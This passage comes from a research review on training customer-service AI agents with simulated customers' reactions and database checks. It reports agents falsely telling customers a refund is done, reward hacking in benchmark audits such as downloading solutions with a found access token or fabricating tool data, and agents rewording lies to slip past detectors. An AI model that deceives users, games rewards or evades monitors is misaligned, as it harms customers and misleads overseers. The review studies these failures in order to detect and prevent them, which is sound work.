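The Ant Group team compared this method with outcome-only GRPO. Both versions started from the same model and used the same simulated customer, tasks and settings, but the outcome-only version discarded the labels. The team trained each version three times at two model sizes on τ-bench airline and retail tasks, then tested them on nine domains from the three generations of the benchmark.

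| Model size | Outcome only | Outcome and reactions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 34.66% | 40.57% | 5.91 points |
| 14 billion parameters | 42.51% | 52.73% | 10.22 points |

Adding user reactions to outcome-based training raised scores in every matched pair of runs, by 4.67 to 6.75 points for the smaller model and 8.62 to 11.91 for the larger. Outcome-only runs differed from each other by well under a point, so the average gain is probably not due to chance.

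Most of the average gain came from two of the nine domains, both telecom. For the larger model, they account for about 9.9 of the 10.2 points. Its success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on τ²-bench telecom and from 50.6% to 82.7% on τ³-bench telecom, while the other seven domains gained about 0.4 points on average. For the smaller model, telecom accounts for 3.8 of the 5.9 points, and the other domains gained about 2.7 points on average.

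τ-bench retail, which comes from one of the two training domains, got worse at both sizes. The smaller model fell from 52.2% with outcome-only training to 43.8% with reactions, below the 47.0% it scored before any training.

The team's explanation is that telecom customers report the effects of the agent's advice. A customer who toggles a setting can say that the phone still has no service, which shows that the last segment didn't work, whereas a retail customer can't tell whether the agent changed the right record. That is a good reason to expect reactions to be informative in telecom, but no telecom reactions entered the reward. The agents trained only on airline and retail customers, so whatever they learned carried over from those domains.

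The team compared the larger model's two trained versions on 114 τ²-bench telecom tasks, with one run each per task. The agent trained with reactions succeeded on 73 tasks where the outcome-only agent failed. In 68 of those, the outcome-only agent had reached the test's error limit. In the paper's example, its errors came from calling tools that only the customer can use, such as the phone's speed test. The agent trained with reactions made the same mistake twice, then gave the customer instructions instead. Perhaps rewarding segments that led to a helpful customer reply taught the agent to involve the customer more, which matters most when the customer has to operate the phone. This would also mean that part of the telecom gain depends on how many errors the test permits.

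Even within telecom, the agent trained with reactions did not do better on every type of task. On τ³-bench tasks about loss of service, it solved 20 of 29 and the outcome-only agent solved 24.

Training with user reactions also helped in two tests outside the family, though less dramatically. On 143 tasks in which an assistant must offer help on a phone without being asked, it raised the number solved from 9 to 15 for the smaller model and from 15 to 19 for the larger. In a benchmark of people and agents working in a shared document or notebook, the agents trained with reactions led on 13 of 16 measures.

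### Changing the weight

The team then changed the reaction term for the smaller model, training one run per variant:

| Reaction term | Weight λ | Average of nine domains | Average of the two telecom domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the right segment | 0.5 | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| Matched to the right segment | 0.1 | 36.78% | 45.61% |
| None (outcome only) | 0 | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| Shifted by one segment | 0.5 | 33.92% | 29.39% |
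| Random values | 0.5 | 32.66% | 26.32% |
| Sign reversed | −0.5 | 15.08% | 17.11% |

Shifting or randomizing the reactions eliminates the gain, so the benefit comes from their content and timing. Giving segments different scores doesn't help by itself.

A weight of 0.1 already produces most of the telecom gain. The overall average at that weight is lower than the telecom figures would lead one to expect, because the other seven domains score about 1.7 points lower on average than with outcome-only training. At a weight of 0.5, those domains score about 1.1 points higher on average than with outcome-only training. Differences this small in single runs could be noise.

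The best weight for user reactions was λ = 0.5, the highest tested, so a higher weight might work better. The team capped λ there to keep the verified outcome dominant, because the reactions come from a simulated customer and an agent could learn to exploit them. The team reports that the reaction term made up 36% of the combined signal for the smaller model and 34% for the larger. It outweighed the outcome term in only 6 of 120 training steps for the smaller model and 1 of 120 for the larger.

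The sign-reversed run makes the cap less reassuring, because it kept the outcome term at full weight and still finished at 15.08%, below the 22.2% the model scored before training. At this weight, a reaction signal that points the wrong way can therefore overwhelm a correct state check. Keeping the reaction term smaller on average doesn't prevent this, because it can still outweigh the outcome term in a single segment. If only one of eight customers reacts well, that customer's reaction adds +1.32 to the segment's reward after weighting, which turns the −0.77 of a failed run into +0.55.

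The reaction term is also the only source of reward differences within a group when all the group's outcomes are the same. This happened in 39.27% of groups for the smaller model and 31.04% for the larger.

| | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All eight runs wrong | 27.60% | 20.00% |
| All eight runs correct | 11.67% | 11.04% |
| Mixed, so the outcome gives a signal | 60.73% | 68.96% |

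An agent trained only on outcomes would learn nothing from these groups. With reactions added, it can learn something, but what it learns may be bad. Suppose all eight kettle runs fail. In six, the agent admits that it couldn't make the refund and the customer pushes back. In the other two, it writes "your refund is done" and the customer closes the conversation. If the eight messages fall at the same position, the false claim gets +0.87 and the honest admission −0.29. The team didn't measure how often this happens, but a customer who can't see the tool log has good reason to close the conversation. The formula can therefore reward lies, as the weighted sum can, in the very groups where the state check doesn't distinguish between runs.

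A smaller weight gives some protection here because this method applies λ after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the false claim's score from +0.87 to +0.17. In the weighted-sum rewards discussed earlier, the division came after the weighting, so it cancelled the weight whenever all the records were wrong.

The team lists other ways the values can mislead. An agent can collect +1 by asking unnecessary questions, since each answer counts as revealing a requested fact. A correct refusal can draw a challenge and earn −1, and a customer can change their mind for reasons unrelated to the agent. During training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% in the first 40 steps to 83% in the last 40, and much of the increase came from customers confirming proposals. Better proposals would produce that rise, but so would learning to ask questions people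 say yes to.

### Satisfaction as the outcome

The food-delivery agents of Gao and colleagues turn the arrangement around. There the simulated customer's final satisfaction is the outcome, and no database check enters the reward. Each turn of the conversation earns:

satisfaction + turn score − λ × (1 if this turn issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

A language model sets the turn score by grading how well the agent's message suits the customer's temperament and the stage of the conversation, how good it is in general, and how well it follows the business rules. The controller described earlier adjusts the penalty λ during training, and it kept vouchers to 30.8% of conversations.

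Vouchers did little to satisfy customers in this simulation. GPT-4.1 and three other large models, without this training, issued vouchers in 70% to 93% of the difficult conversations and scored only 1.73 to 2.18 out of 5 for satisfaction. The trained agent, which has seven billion parameters, scored 2.74 and issued far fewer vouchers. Most customers in the difficult setting insist on a full refund, which the agent has no tool to make. This probably explains why even good agents score poorly.

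Gao and colleagues also trained an agent on the turn scores alone, without satisfaction or the voucher price. It had the highest logic mark (10.21 out of 12, against 10.07 for the full reward), but satisfaction fell to 2.42 and vouchers rose to 41.2%. Training without the turn scores lowered the logic mark to 9.56. Because the first variant drops both satisfaction and the voucher price, its results don't isolate the effect of the customer's opinion.

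The reliability of the satisfaction gains depends partly on who gave the ratings. Qwen2.5-32B played the customer and graded the turns in training, while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the tests, so the agent didn't just learn one model's quirks. But both customers were language models that worked from the same kind of persona, gave the same kind of rating, and judged the conversation without seeing any records.

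Two of the published conversations show that such a rating can miss a false promise. In one, a customer refuses to send a photo of a bad meal and demands a refund. The trained agent ends by writing "I will initiate the refund process immediately", although its instructions forbid promising refunds and it has no way to make one. The customer gave it 2 out of 5, and the model grading its logic gave it 12 out of 12, even though the grading rules deduct a point for refund promises. Gao and colleagues present the conversation as a good example of policy enforcement. In the other, an agent trained only on example conversations tells a similar customer that it can't process a refund. It got 1 out of 5 from the customer and 8 out of 12 for logic. That agent also repeated itself a lot, which may explain its lower marks, and two conversations can't show how often a false promise scores higher. But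 checking the records for a refund would have caught this one.

Training on satisfaction didn't make the agents worse at database work. Gao and colleagues tested them on τ²-bench, which wasn't used in training. On airline tasks, the larger agent left the database in the correct state 32% of the time, compared with 26% for the version trained only on example conversations, a difference of three tasks out of 50. On retail tasks, the rate rose from 45.2% to 49.1%. Neither gain is large, but an agent that had mainly learned to flatter users would probably have scored lower.

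### When per-turn rewards backfire

More feedback per episode can also make an agent worse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on τ-bench airline tasks and tested them on τ²-bench airline. They added rewards for individual tool calls, based on the answer key rather than the customer. A call that matched the key earned 1, a look-up earned 0.3, a change that wasn't in the key earned 0.1, and an error lost 0.1.

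Modecrua and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model started at 58%. It rose to 68% when trained on the outcome alone but fell to 54% with these extra rewards. The two runs also used different learning rates, and the researchers attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to that, leaving about 4 points for the reward design. Another of their outcome-only runs, which used ordinary GRPO, also finished at 54%, so the training method mattered at least as much as the reward.

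The diagnosis of the rewards is still useful. Nearly every run includes look-ups, so a reward for them hardly distinguishes one run from another and shrinks to about +0.05 after the comparison with the group. In a failed run, the same turns also receive an outcome score of about −0.87. The sum is negative, so training discourages the look-ups that the extra reward was meant to encourage.

To repair this, they compared how often each kind of call occurred in successful and failed runs, using 5,952 recordings. Look-ups were about equally common in both (50.1% and 50.0%), so they set the reward for look-ups to zero. They changed the reward for changes that the key didn't call for from +0.1 to −0.1. They also made the comparison with the key ignore harmless differences, such as a number stored as text, and reduced the weight of the separate outcome score to 0.3. The repaired version reached 69.5%,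 passing three more of the 200 conversations (50 tasks with four attempts each) than the outcome-only version. Its lead in consistency was larger, as it passed 53% of the tasks on all four attempts, compared with 44%.

The same measurement would also work for customer reactions. "Reveal piece" is the most common label in the Ant Group data and, like a look-up, appears several times in nearly every competent conversation. If it occurs as often in failed runs as in successful ones, a developer could set its value to zero before training. The existing logs are enough to check this, since they include each run's labels and outcome.

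### Reactions as coaching notes

Reducing a reaction to −1, 0 or +1 loses most of what the customer expressed. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reaction as text. Its simulated customer, a model that Meta trained on human conversations, writes a private thought before each message. In the kettle example, the thought might be that the agent has asked for the order number again and the customer is losing patience.

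During training, a coach turns the private thought and the customer's next message into short notes on how the agent could have served the customer better. A copy of the agent's model then receives the notes and the conversation, and re-scores the agent's reply word by word. Training moves the agent towards the copy's scores, so the agent learns to act as if it had the notes, although it never receives them once deployed. This coaching happens alongside reinforcement learning on task rewards. Phan and colleagues report that it improved the agents further with all nine simulated customers in their tests, none of which had been used in training.

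The notes can show which sentence was confusing and why, which a single number can't, but they reveal a missing refund only if the customer notices it. If the customer believes the agent's false claim that "your refund is done", their private thoughts are contented and a coach working from them has nothing to correct, so here too the task reward has to penalize the lie.

Phan and colleagues also found that agents trained with their simulated customer did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer, again with all nine test customers. A likely reason is that ordinary models make the task too easy when they play the customer, as Zhou and colleagues also found. In Phan and colleagues' comparison on τ-bench, an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4% to 84.4% with leading models as customers. The 63.6% matches the earlier figure for GPT-5.2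 with people, so if they reused those conversations, some of the gap comes from comparing two different agents.

### The missing experiment

The five training studies combine the signals in different ways:

| Study | What the outcome reward measures | What the simulated user adds to training | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Task completion | Nothing | Model size and the example conversations |
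| *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* | Final state | A value for each reaction | The weight, timing and sign of the reactions |
| Gao and colleagues | Final satisfaction | The outcome itself | The price of vouchers and the parts of the reward |
| Modecrua and colleagues | Final state | Nothing | Rewards for tool calls |
| Phan and colleagues | Task reward | Text that becomes coaching notes | The simulated user and the coaching |

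None of these five trained an agent on a final user verdict and a state check together while varying the weight between them, and none multiplied the two. The thresholds worked out earlier, such as the weight above which a false claim increases the agent's reward, therefore remain untested calculations.

The Ant Group experiment comes closest to combining a user's verdict with a database check, but its weight of 0.5 doesn't carry over to a verdict on the whole conversation. Its runs average eight or nine user reactions, and each reaction affects only the segment before it. A final verdict would apply to everything the agent wrote, as the outcome does, so a customer who believed a false claim would reward everything that led up to it.

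## When is a disagreement evidence of an exploit?

During training, the simulated user's verdict and the database check will soon disagree on many episodes. Some of these episodes will be exploits, and others will be ordinary mistakes by the agent, the simulated user or the author of the answer key. A developer who treats them all as cheating will punish good work and fix the wrong thing.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, offer a test for telling the two apart. They audited 3,810 recorded runs that had passed one of five benchmarks for programming, computer work and tool use, none of them about customer service. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't really solve the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record shows three things:

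- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or deliberately misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do this, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- **Grade relevance:** the behaviour affected the score, or was meant to.

Two of their cases show what counts as a violation. In one, a weather tool returned an error instead of past temperatures. The agent gave three temperatures that appear in no tool output, attributed them to Japan's weather agency, and used one in the graded calculation. This was a violation. In the other, a web page returned only its opening sentence, and the agent claimed that the article confirmed its answer. The agent did not earn its pass, but nothing showed that the invented claim had caused it, so this was not a violation.

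Whether a disagreement between the simulated user and the database check is evidence of an exploit depends on the reward formula. If an agent falsely claims to have issued a refund and the simulated user believes it, the agent still earns some reward under a weighted sum, so the claim is an exploit. Under a product, the failed database check reduces the reward to zero, so the claim is only an attempted exploit. An exploit that earns reward under a product has to satisfy both signals, so it never appears among the disagreements.

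Intent matters less in training than in an audit, because GRPO reinforces a false claim that earns reward whether or not the agent had evidence that it was false. It is more useful to distinguish faults in the agent's behaviour from faults in the measurement.

### Approved but wrong

When the customer approves and the state check fails, the tool log and the messages can usually separate four causes:

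| Cause | Evidence in the log | Example with the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The agent reports an action, but the log has no successful call for it | "Your refund is done", with no return call or one that ended in an error |
| Lenient or confused customer | The messages openly conflict with the customer's private instruction | The agent says the $65 is going to the payment card, and a customer who was told to ask for the gift card says thanks |
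| Honest slip | The call succeeded with a wrong value, and the messages don't reveal it | The agent returns the lamp as well, but mentions only the kettle |
| Faulty answer key | The calls comply with the service policy, and several runs reach the same final database, which differs from the key | The key has the refund on the payment card, although the customer's instruction asks for the gift card |

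The quickest test is to list the actions the agent says it has completed and look for a successful tool call for each. "I've set up the return" belongs on that list, and if the agent had just received an error from the return tool, it had evidence that the claim was false. "I'll set up the return now" is a promise, so if the customer leaves at that point, the simulated user ended the conversation too early.

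A developer can decide whether the customer was at fault by borrowing the criteria in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026), which used deliberately difficult simulated customers and had to separate hard conversations from unfair ones. Language models judge whether the customer stated or confirmed every necessary fact before the agent supplied it. They also judge whether the customer was natural, consistent, willing to make progress, not too repetitive, and still pursuing the assigned goal. Between 86% and 100% of first attempts passed with ordinary simulated customers, depending on the benchmark and the agent, but only 46% passed with one hand-written "emotional" customer in one retail test.

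Sharma and colleagues discard invalid conversations and rerun the task. In training, this could delete the episodes a developer wants to find. Suppose the agent writes "your refund is done" before the customer has mentioned the gift card. The customer leaves without giving a necessary fact, so the conversation counts as invalid and the false claim is dropped from the data. This example is inferred from their definition of an invalid conversation, not taken from a case they report, but it's a good reason to compare the agent's claims with its tool calls before judging the customer.

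### Correct but rejected

When the records are right and the customer is unhappy, the causes look different:

| Cause | Evidence in the log | Example with the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Proper refusal | The agent looked up the deciding fact, changed nothing and gave the rule | It reads the delivery date and explains the 30-day limit |
| Poor manners | The required change is there, and the customer complains about how the agent behaved | It asks for the order number four times |
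| Missing information | The required change is there, but the agent never described it | It makes the refund and writes only "Done", so the customer doesn't know where the money went |
| Agent did nothing | No tool calls, few or no messages, and a key that requires no change | It never answers a customer whose return is too late |

Only the last of these is a likely exploit, and it gains the agent reward whenever passing the state check is enough to earn some, as with a weighted sum or a state gate. Poor manners and missing information are real faults that the user verdict is meant to catch, so the agent should lose some reward for them.

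Refusing a request and staying silent leave the database in the same state, but the logs differ. A proper refusal includes a look-up of the delivery date. An agent that cites the 30-day limit without that look-up may have been right by luck. The policy answer in the five-way survey also helps to distinguish a refusal from silence.

### How much one disagreement proves

A single disagreement can be weak evidence of an exploit, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training episodes are exploits under a weighted-sum reward. In 18 of them the customer approves but the state check fails, and the other two pass both. The same disagreement occurs in 8% of the 980 honest episodes, or about 78, because of slips, lenient customers and faulty answer keys. Only about 19% of these disagreements are therefore exploits.

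| | Approved but wrong | Any other result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not an exploit | 78 | 902 | 980 |
| Total | 96 | 904 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability that an episode is an exploit from 2% to about 19% (18 / 96), but about four out of five flagged episodes are still not exploits.

The result depends heavily on how common exploits are and how often honest episodes look the same. The first row repeats the example, and the others change one number each:

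| Exploits per 1,000 episodes | Honest episodes that are approved but wrong | Chance that a flagged episode is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 19% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 8% | 56% |
| 20 | 42% | 4% |

The last row corresponds to a customer about as lenient as the transcript judge in Im's study, where the judge approved a wrong result in 43% of all episodes. With such a customer, a disagreement is almost no evidence of cheating.

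Evidence from the log can make it much easier to tell which disagreements are exploits. Suppose that in 15 of the 18 flagged exploits, but only four of the 78 innocent episodes, the agent claims an action that has no successful call in the log. Then 15 of the 19 flagged episodes with that pattern are exploits, or 79%, compared with 19% of all flagged episodes. These figures are invented, but the pattern is useful in general because slips and faulty keys rarely produce a claim without a call.

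### Comparing tasks and checkpoints

Comparing how often each task's runs are flagged can also remove innocent flags. Suppose the 1,000 episodes are ten runs each of 100 tasks, and four tasks have faulty keys that cause all ten of their runs to be flagged. Those runs account for 40 of the 78 innocent flags. Setting the four tasks aside raises the chance that a remaining flag is an exploit from 19% to 32%.

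A cluster of flags on one task doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because violations can cluster too. Luo and colleagues found that they did so around a few recurring weak points, the most important being a programming project's version history, where agents could find the reference solution. When the key is faulty, the runs tend to reach the same final database through calls that comply with the service policy, whereas runs that exploit a loophole tend to skip the same step. Rerunning the task with a different simulated customer can show whether the customer was the cause.

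Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. Customers may approve a growing share of failed episodes during training because the agent is learning to deceive them, but ordinary improvement can produce the same pattern. In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a telephone system that recommended restaurants and pubs (*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*). Paid callers had a set task and pressed 1 if they thought they had completed it. A program compared the information the system gave with the task.

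| | Random behaviour | While learning from callers | Trained earlier on simulated callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Incomplete tasks that callers approved | 26% | 57% | 68% |
| Approved but incomplete, as a share of all dialogues (calculated) | 21% | 26% | 25% |

Callers approved incomplete tasks at the highest rate with the system that had never learned from human ratings, so learning to fool callers can't explain that rate. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily recognize failure when a system behaves irrationally, but are less sure when it behaves sensibly and then lean towards approval.

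The last row, approved failures as a share of all dialogues, barely changes after the first column because the better systems also failed less often. A developer who tracked only approval among failures would see an alarming rise. Neither measure shows whether an agent lied. A better indicator is how often the agent claims to have acted without making the tool call, measured at several checkpoints on the same tasks, with the same simulated customer and answer keys.

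Comparing models on the same tasks matters because agents that stop cheating may start failing. In one comparison in the audit by Luo and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 had violations on 73% of the programming tasks it passed, and its successor Fable 5.1 on 11%. But Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so most of the drop remains. The two models may also have had different access to the internet and to version histories, so the drop doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is more honest.

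### What to do with a flagged episode

A developer has four main responses:

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give zero reward | The agent lied or did nothing | It punishes correct work if the key is wrong |
| Drop the episode | The customer strayed from the instruction | The sample loses hard conversations, and some lies go unpunished |
| Send it for review | The log doesn't settle the cause | It takes people's time |
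| Repair the task | Flags cluster on the same task | The repair may leave another loophole open or make the task unsolvable |

Dropping an episode can favour lying over an honest failure. In the earlier group of eight kettle runs, giving the two false claims zero reward scores them −0.375, the same as the three mistaken refusals. If the developer drops the false claims instead, the average reward of the remaining six runs rises to 0.5, so each refusal scores −0.5 while the false claims get no score. Training then makes the refusals less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else the agent might do, including lying. If the customer caused the problem, rerunning the task with a new conversation is safer than dropping the episode.

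Reading every disagreement takes a lot of work. In the illustrative example, reviewers would read about five flagged episodes for each exploit they found. Checking first for claims without calls would cut the reading from 96 episodes to 19 but would miss three exploits.

Repairs need testing with new runs. Luo and colleagues distinguish blocking the route an agent used from protecting the information it was after. In one programming task, an agent had found protected material in the version history. After a patch, replaying the agent's command no longer worked, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed that copy, new runs by two models never reached the protected material, and one run passed honestly.

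The equivalent mistake for a service agent would be to penalize the sentence "your refund is done", because the agent could switch to "the $65 is on its way". Comparing what the agent told the customer with the tool log would work for both sentences.

A repair can also make a task too hard to be useful. Three models had solved a robot-modelling task by downloading a published description of the robot. After the researchers blocked the network, each model got three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed.

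### Learning only from agreement

The 2011 experiment led spoken-dialogue researchers to the filter described earlier, which keeps only conversations where the caller's verdict and the objective check agree. According to the table above, the two disagreed in about 30% of the dialogues collected while the system was learning, and in about nine in ten of those disagreements the caller had approved an incomplete task.

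Gašić and colleagues trained one system on 1,952 recorded dialogues and another on only the 1,362 where the two verdicts matched. The second system did better in 2,000 test conversations with a simulated caller, despite training on 30% fewer dialogues.

Two years later, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues applied the filter during live training in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*. They discarded 193 of 1,274 dialogues, or 15%. The system trained on 1,000 calls with people succeeded 96.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the better of two systems trained on simulated callers. This compares training on people with training on simulations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

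*Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) describes using the same filter to improve a system already trained on example conversations. After 200 filtered dialogues, the share of callers who reported success rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, but given the uncertainty in both figures, the gain could be due to chance. This study also had no unfiltered version for comparison.

The direct evidence for the filter is mixed. It helped in the 2011 test with simulated callers, but the 2016 comparison by Su and colleagues favoured a system trained on callers' verdicts alone. At the rate of conflict that Zhou and colleagues found, the filter would also discard almost half of a service agent developer's data.

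The researchers also designed the filter to remove callers' mistakes, not to catch a system that had learned to deceive them.

### Why agreement doesn't prove honesty

An exploit that satisfies both signals passes the filter and earns full reward under a product. Audits of passing runs give some idea of how often agents pass without earning it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes one for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The largest K2-Horizon model passed 500 of 712 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol then read each passing run alongside the reference solution and flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as reward hacking:

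| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup files | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the public project on which the task was based | 5 |
| Used correct answers visible in files that came with the task | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. The flagged runs came from only 10 of the 89 tasks, and all five copied fixes came from one task.

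In one run, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database but accidentally deleted the file it needed. It found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, located the task in the benchmark's public collection and downloaded the data. It then recovered all 11 records. The final state was correct and would have satisfied a customer who could see only the result, so the problem is visible only in the record of the agent's actions.

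The user can also leak the answer. In another Terminal-Bench case, from the audit by Luo and colleagues, the user gave the agent the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code that the agent was supposed to calculate. The agent put an invented constant into its calculation, which produced a code starting with those six characters, and it passed. Luo and colleagues don't say whether a language model played this user, but Jain and Sandhu found that simulated customers can leak answers too. If the kettle customer says "I want my $65 back", an agent can repeat "65" and satisfy τ-bench's text check without looking up the price.

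Neither audit measures how often service agents cheat, because terminal tasks give agents internet access and files that a refund tool doesn't. Their verdicts are also uncertain. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. The automated judges matched all 31, but that comparison excludes the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

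In the illustrative example, the 904 episodes without a flag include two exploits that both signals missed. A reviewer who read 100 of those episodes at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of the two. Searching all the logs for suspicious patterns, such as an agent claiming an action without making the call, would take less work. Luo and colleagues use such a search to guide their judges, but the judges still read every passing run, even when the search finds nothing.

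### Could punishing disagreement teach agents to hide it?

An agent penalized for disagreements might learn to eliminate them without becoming more honest. How likely this is depends on what triggers the penalty.

If a failed database check is what flags a suspected exploit, hiding one is difficult on tasks that require a change to the database. The agent can pass the check only by making the records match the answer key, which usually means doing the work. Training pressure would instead push exploits towards tasks where the check is weak, such as those where the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. On those tasks, an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund satisfies both the simulated user and the database check.

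If the penalty depends on a language model that looks for false claims, the agent can hide a lie much more easily, because it can change its words. For example, "You should be all set" implies a refund without stating one. A detector trained or tested on plain lies might miss it, and the measured rate of lying would fall while customers were still waiting for their refunds. This is a reason to base the reward on records where possible and to keep some text detectors out of training, so that they remain a reliable way to measure lying.

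A penalty for episodes that are approved but wrong can also encourage an agent to stop answering as much as to admit failure. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail. Two lie to the customer, three admit the failure, and three stop answering. If each lie earns −0.5 and everything else earns 0, then after subtracting the group average, the lying runs score −0.375 and the other six score +0.125 each. Training discourages lying but doesn't favour admission over silence, because any behaviour that leaves the customer unhappy avoids the penalty. To favour admission, the developer needs a separate reward for telling the customer what went wrong.

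Training can remove an exploit without a special penalty when other behaviour earns more reward. In the SQL pilot by Rai and colleagues, the agent stopped reading planted answers because honest queries, which usually worked, earned more. A service agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has no such reliable alternative, so vague wording that slips past a detector may earn it more reward than anything else it tries.

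None of the training studies on service agents described earlier penalized disagreement or tested whether agents learned to disguise false claims, so both arguments remain untested for these agents.

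## What can replace the database check when a task has none?

The methods described so far depend on a program that compares the final records with a correct answer. Many customer-service tasks don't allow that comparison, for one of four reasons:

| Situation | Example | What can stand in for the database check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing should change | The kettle arrived 45 days ago, so the agent should refuse the return | Required statements and checks on the tool log |
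| The customer makes the change | The kettle needs a reset that only the customer can do | A simulated device that a program can read |
| No working backend exists | The shop has no test copy of its refund system | A proxy state, or a test system that models build |
| Success depends on the customer's judgment | The customer wants help choosing a gift | The simulated customer's rating, compared with people's ratings |

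### When nothing should change

On a refusal task, the records can't distinguish a proper refusal from silence, so a developer has to check the tool log and the messages as well. Here is how four checks would treat four endings of the 45-day kettle task, if the agent that falsely claims a refund had read the delivery date first:

| Check | Explained refusal | Silence | False claim of a refund | Refusal without reading the date |
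|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order is unchanged | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A tool result showed the delivery date | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A message mentions the 30-day limit | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No message claims a refund | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Only the explained refusal passes all four checks. A program can run the first three, but the last needs a language model. The second check should accept any tool result that contains the date, because a check for one particular call would fail an agent that saw the date by listing all the customer's orders.

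When a task asks a question, the answer key can require the agent's reply to contain a certain piece of text, but an agent that sends all the data will pass. Asking the agent to put its answer in a separate field prevents this, because the field holds only one answer.

Another option is to have the agent record its refusal in the database. The shop could give the agent a tool that logs why it closed a case, such as "return refused, past 30 days", much as the banking tasks require the agent to log a customer's reason for closing a card. An agent that does nothing would then fail the ordinary database check. An agent could still log the refusal without telling the customer, so the check on the messages is still needed.

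### When the customer makes the change

Suppose the kettle won't heat until the customer holds down a reset button. The shop's records stay the same whether or not the agent's advice works. A developer can give the simulated customer a mock kettle, like the mock phone in the telecom tasks, with one tool that holds down the button and another that reads the temperature. After the conversation, a program checks whether the kettle heats.

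The program has to check the kettle's state directly, because simulated customers sometimes report actions they didn't take. One in Jain and Sandhu's study said it had turned off airplane mode when it hadn't. The customer's tool calls also help explain failures. If the agent gave the right instruction but the tool calls show that the customer never followed it, the developer should rerun the task instead of penalizing the agent.

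The same tools can improve the user verdict, if the private instruction tells the customer to read the temperature before approving.

Some actions are hard to simulate, such as packing a kettle well enough that it doesn't break in the post. For these, the developer can only check that the agent gave the right instructions.

### When no working backend exists

A realistic test system takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, took 14 months and about 60,000 lines of code for its engine alone, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Their team at PayPal developed Proxy State-Based Evaluation, which replaces a test system's backend with language models.

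Each task starts from a scenario file that lists the customer's goal, facts about the customer, facts about the system, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. In the published example, a customer with a $100 balance wants size 10 white running shoes that the balance can cover. If the balance is too low, the agent should add money but must not buy anything yet. This customer always adds $200 at a time. The expected final state is a balance of $300 and no purchases.

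The expected behaviour is to show no shoes, because the only running shoes in the catalogue cost $139 and the customer has $100. That is debatable, since the customer can afford the shoes once the agent has added the $200. Replacing the database with language models doesn't remove mistakes in the answer key.

The kettle task would run like this:

1. The simulated customer asks for the return, and the agent sends a request to an account tool in plain language.
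2. A language model plays the tool. It reads the system facts and the current proxy state, then replies that the refund succeeded or failed.
3. Another model, the state tracker, reads the whole history and writes down the current records. It changes a record only if the tool reported success, so the gift card goes from $10 to $75.
4. When the customer ends the conversation or reaches the limit of ten turns, a judge compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario file. It decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the customer was at fault.

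A separate judge checks for invented information from the tools or the customer. It found invented information from the tools in 1.33% of conversations and from the customer in 0.67%. The goal judge attributed failures to the customer in 3.55% of conversations with an efficient customer and in about 5% of those with a confused or vague customer. A developer could rerun those conversations.

Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios, 157 for training and 51 for testing, and ran each test scenario ten times. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to imitate successful runs, using the judge to decide which runs counted as successes:

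| Training examples | Goals completed |
|---|---|
| None | 65.64% |
| The agent's own successes | 67.11% |
| Successes of a larger model, Qwen3-235B | 70.87% |
| Successes of GPT-5 | 77.34% |

Imitating its own successes improved the agent's success rate by less than one test scenario, which is worth about two points. Imitating GPT-5's successes helped much more, particularly in conversations of five or more turns, where the success rate rose from 42.75% to 69.44%. These results don't show what would happen in reinforcement learning, where the agent can explore ways to earn the judge's approval.

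### How accurate are the judge and the tracker?

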